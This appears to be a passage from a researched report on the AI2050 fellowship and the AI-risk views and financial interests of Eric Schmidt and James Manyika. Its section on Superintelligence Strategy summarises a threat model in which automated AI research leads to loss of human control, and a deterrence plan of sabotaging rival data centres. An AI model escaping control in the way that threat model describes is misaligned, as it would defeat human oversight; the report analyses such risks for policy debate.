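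Transluce's purpose is very similar to that of Steinhardt's AI2050 project, so the award may have helped him develop the idea. But Schmidt Sciences mentions Transluce only as an achievement of a past fellow and does not claim the fellowship paid for it.

The same caution applies to other successes. Schmidt Sciences also points out that Rus co-founded Liquid AI and pioneered liquid neural networks, which are small networks that keep learning after training. Her group had published on these networks before AI2050 began. Hendrycks is well known for MMLU, a widely used test of language models, but it also predates his award. He later wrote a paper on AI strategy with Eric Schmidt.

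There seems to be no public evaluation of AI2050. The publications page of Schmidt Sciences' 2025 report lists work from the programme, including papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in December 2025. This confirms that fellows are producing research, but most successful academics would have published papers without the fellowship.

A proper evaluation would compare fellows with similar researchers who did not receive an award. Schmidt Sciences could probably do this because it knows which nominees narrowly missed out, but it does not publish their names, so outsiders cannot.

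### The separate safety programme

On 18 February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million in awards for AI safety research outside AI2050. If 15% to 35% of AI2050's announced money has gone to safety, the fellowship has committed roughly $9 million to $22 million to it over five years, so this single round of awards may have matched the fellowship's entire commitment to safety.

The effort now seems to be called Science of Trustworthy AI. Its grantees had papers at NeurIPS in December 2025. It is less clear how much it has awarded since the first $10 million.

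AI2050 chooses fellows through closed nomination, and safety researchers compete with economists and chemists for places. The separate Science of Trustworthy AI programme funds only safety research and has invited proposals through public calls, so researchers can apply without a nominator. The same person can receive money from both. Andriushchenko, a 2026 AI2050 fellow, also appears under Science of Trustworthy AI in Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* list, so it may be hard to tell which programme to credit for his results.

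## What have Eric Schmidt and James Manyika said about AI risk?

Both co-chairs have said that AI could do great harm, and both have ties to companies that build it. Schmidt's warnings are blunter, while Manyika writes mostly about what has to go right.

### Schmidt's early warnings

At AI2050's launch in February 2022, Eric Schmidt told Schmidt Futures that in the early days of social media, "no one thought these platforms would be used to disrupt elections", and that he wanted people to be better prepared for AI's unintended consequences. He also said AI could be "a massive force for good". Wendy Schmidt said AI "will not recognize our ethics, values and freedoms" unless people design it to, a concern close to what researchers call the alignment problem.

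In the spring of 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a six-month halt to developing more advanced AI. Schmidt opposed the halt "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023). A month later, at a Wall Street Journal summit for chief executives, he called AI an "existential risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people*. He defined this as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which is looser than the usual definition of human extinction or something equally permanent.

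Schmidt thought AI would "reasonably soon" be able to discover new kinds of biology and find zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. He called these abilities "fiction today", but leading models can now find such flaws. He compared AI to nuclear technology and feared that "evil people" would misuse it, according to the Australian Computer Society.

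Someone can consistently think AI may kill many people and still oppose a pause, if only the more careful developers would observe it. But the China argument depends on how far behind China was. Schmidt later said that in 2025 he had estimated the gap at one to two years. If the gap was at least that wide in 2023, a six-month pause would have reduced the American lead without ending it.

### Superintelligence Strategy

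Schmidt's most detailed work on AI risk is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, a 2023 AI2050 fellow, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They treat superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) as a matter of national security. They describe three threats: a state could use AI to dominate its rivals, terrorists could use it to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and people could lose control of it.

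They are most alarmed about AI that does AI research. Suppose a developer has an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They write that if anyone starts such a process at full speed with the best existing safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They fear that officials in a race might accept a risk of 10% or more. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

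Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies:

- Leaving AI unrestricted would help terrorists.
- A voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the same dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger the halt, and nobody could check that rivals had stopped.
- An American crash programme to build superintelligence first would push China to sabotage it.

Their own strategy begins with a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would wreck any state's attempt to win the AI race outright before it succeeded, so no state tries. Rivals might start by spying, then quietly corrupt the training of a model, then openly hack a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. Burying the data centre for protection would make it take three to five times as long to build,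 and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the great powers. They want states to make it safer by spelling out how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

The second part is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, who are harder to deter. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and a smuggled chip could shut down if it detected that it had crossed a border. Companies would block dangerous requests and guard their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

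The third part is national competitiveness. The West relies on Taiwan for its best AI chips, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments pay for chip factories at home. They also recommend secure supplies of military drones, easier immigration for AI scientists and laws for AI agents.

A serious objection to MAIM is that rivals have to notice a dangerous project in time. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a project to build superintelligence may look much like a data centre that serves ordinary customers. If AI research were running ten times faster than normal, a rival that took six weeks to discover this and respond would miss more than a year's worth of normal progress. A government that fears acting too late may therefore attack too early, and perhaps hit a harmless project.

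Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, and that AI inspectors could report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. They admit this technology is speculative. If it worked, it would also weaken their case against a moratorium, which rests partly on the lack of any way to verify one. They could still reply that a treaty needs the threat of force behind it, which a voluntary halt lacks.

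### From "underhyped" to jobs and China

At the TED conference in April 2025, Schmidt called AI "underhyped". He thought people were judging it by chatbots and overlooking its progress in planning and strategy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had called for a halt to work on AI agents. Schmidt said Bengio's concerns were legitimate but that stopping would not work in a competitive world market.

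Schmidt's statements in 2026 have been more about China and jobs. At an event in Washington in May, he said the limits on chip sales to China that he had worked for were starting to fail, according to ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026). Chinese companies had built top models on weaker chips. He welcomed the competition but disliked China's focus on open-source AI, because it was largely outside the control of the US or anyone else.

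This is a problem for his own strategy. If developers can build strong models on weaker chips and then publish the weights, tracking the best chips will do much less to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

In July he signed an open letter with more than 200 economists and technology leaders. It came from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, whose director, Erik Brynjolfsson, was one of the first AI2050 fellows. Sunil (2026) reports in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* that the signatories warned AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" as well as big gains in living standards, and called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it.

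By October Schmidt was advising employers on the layoffs. He said in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that a company of 10,000 people probably has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need" and should find a legal and humane way to move them out. *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026) also describes his speech to graduates in Arizona earlier in the year. Some students booed when he turned to AI, and he told them to get on the "rocket ship".

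Later that month he said China was about six months behind and predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models. He also said that China was not America's enemy and that the two countries should talk and cooperate, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper and may have picked his friendliest remarks.

In November Schmidt complained that the AI industry talks about "all the negatives" and does "a terrible job of marketing our benefits", according to TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*. TechRadar's writer replied that millions of people have used chatbots and can see the benefits, but still dislike other effects of AI. Schmidt has also made some of the most memorable negative statements about AI.

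In September, Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) reported Schmidt's answer to what people should do if AI becomes too advanced for them to understand: "Turn it off." He may have said it earlier. In his paper with Hendrycks and Wang, he explains that turning AI off could be hard because an economy may depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

Schmidt has expressed both hope and alarm about AI since 2022. The danger he stresses has changed from elections to mass killing, then to war and loss of control, and most recently to jobs. Some of this change probably reflects his audience, since a fund manager and a national security expert ask different questions.

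### Manyika

Manyika's usual phrase is "getting AI right". His *Getting AI Right* introduced the 2022 issue of *Daedalus* on AI and society, and he used the phrase again in 2024 for an essay subtitled "A 2050 Thought Experiment". In that essay, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), he wrote that the world was struggling with how to get AI right "for good reason". In a commentary for Fortune (2024), he said success would bring help with everyday tasks and ambitious projects, and more innovation. His list of hard problems describes the dangers he sees more fully, from biased outputs to AGI that people cannot control.

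The thought experiment is a good way to find research projects. But because it assumes success, it doesn't show how likely failure is, or what to do if powerful AI arrives before problem 3, on control and alignment, is solved.

In May 2023 he endorsed a much starker warning by signing the one-sentence statement from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no particular measures.

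Manyika also co-chaired the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to Noema's *James Manyika*. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body recommended an international scientific panel, regular talks between governments and a fund to help poorer countries benefit from AI. It did not recommend creating an international agency with power to inspect or stop AI projects for the time being. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up the panel and the talks.

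Manyika's most contentious statement for Google came in February 2025, when he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced new AI principles in a blog post. The principles no longer included Google's promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The two men pointed to global competition and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Autonomous weapons are on Manyika's own list of dangers for AI2050. A company that drops such a promise makes it a little harder for others to keep theirs, though Manyika could argue that democracies need these tools to defend themselves.

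Much of Manyika's more recent work is about the benefits of AI. Manyika (2026) introduced another issue of *Daedalus* on AI, about scientific discovery. He is less worried than Schmidt about employment. The 2026 Platformer column *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* discusses his view that AI automates tasks more readily than whole jobs.

The two views of employment conflict less than they seem to. If AI takes over half of what each of ten people does, it has not automated anyone's whole job, but the employer may still decide that five people are enough. That decision depends largely on whether there is more work for the other five to do.

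### Where they differ

The worst cases Schmidt describes mostly involve enemies, such as terrorists with a new virus or a rival state with superintelligence, though the 2025 paper treats loss of control as equally serious. Manyika lists many of the same dangers but does not rank them. He signed the extinction statement, which suggests that he takes the worst outcomes seriously, but he has said much less than Schmidt about how they might happen.

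Neither Schmidt nor Manyika has made slowing AI development a main demand. Schmidt has argued against voluntary halts since 2023. Yet he and his co-authors call a full-speed effort to automate AI research "currently ill-advised", and they hope that the threat of sabotage will delay superintelligence. So he seems to accept delay if it is backed by force. Manyika's position is less clear, because his goal of getting AI right is compatible with almost any pace of development.

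Schmidt and Manyika differ most on what governments should do. Schmidt wants them to spy on dangerous projects, prepare to sabotage them, track chips and build factories. The UN body that Manyika co-chaired wanted governments to share scientific knowledge and help poorer countries. Schmidt's plan might stop a reckless government but could start a war. The UN plan is much safer, but it would do little to stop a government that ignores it.

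### Are the co-chairs independent?

Schmidt has a large financial interest in AI. He invested tens of millions of dollars in Anthropic in 2021, when the company was worth $461 million, and owns about 1% of it, according to The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026). Its anonymous sources did not make clear whether he had sold any shares since, and Schmidt declined to comment. He has known Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, since at least 2018, according to Osmonbekov's *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (2026).

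Osmonbekov put the 1% stake at as much as $20 billion if Anthropic went public at its $2 trillion target. That is 160 times the AI2050 pledge. In the Norwegian interview, Schmidt dismissed the idea of an AI bubble and praised the growth of Anthropic's revenue, according to InternetUA's *ШІ змінить усе* (2026).

Schmidt has also invested in Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs. He owns a company that makes military drones, and his 2025 paper urges governments to secure the supply of such drones. Manyika reports to Google's chief executive and oversees Google Research, according to Schmidt Sciences' *James Manyika*. Google's parent company is another major investor in Anthropic.

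Some of these interests overlap with the fellowship. Roger Grosse, a 2024 Senior Fellow, works on Anthropic's alignment team. Fei-Fei Li, a 2023 Senior Fellow, later co-founded World Labs. Both are leading researchers whom almost any committee might choose, so their selection is not evidence of favouritism. But the co-chairs have a stake in some of the companies their fellows work for, and the selection process is closed.

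Journalists have criticised Schmidt's influence in government on similar grounds. In March 2022, a month after AI2050 launched, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two people in the White House science office, and that the office's lawyer had raised ethical concerns. Schmidt Futures replied that it was one of several organisations helping an office that had long been short of money.

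That October, CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the government's commission on AI and national security, without the public knowing the details. His spokesperson said he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. The rules themselves may have been too weak, since they allowed someone to advise the government on an industry while investing in it.

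AI2050's main safeguard is that it expects fellows to make their results public and open-source. Neither Google nor Anthropic can then keep a useful result to itself, and other researchers can check the work. This helps, but only after the programme has chosen its fellows. Because nominations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the programme passed over someone whose project would have been awkward for the co-chairs.

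There is some evidence that the programme tolerates projects that are awkward for AI companies. Stuart Russell, one of its first fellows, wants to move research away from the giant neural networks that Google and Anthropic depend on. But he studies a technical alternative, which threatens those companies less than a campaign for strict limits on their data centres would. A stronger safeguard would be a published rule keeping the co-chairs out of decisions about people who work for companies they run or invest in, but AI2050 does not seem to have one.
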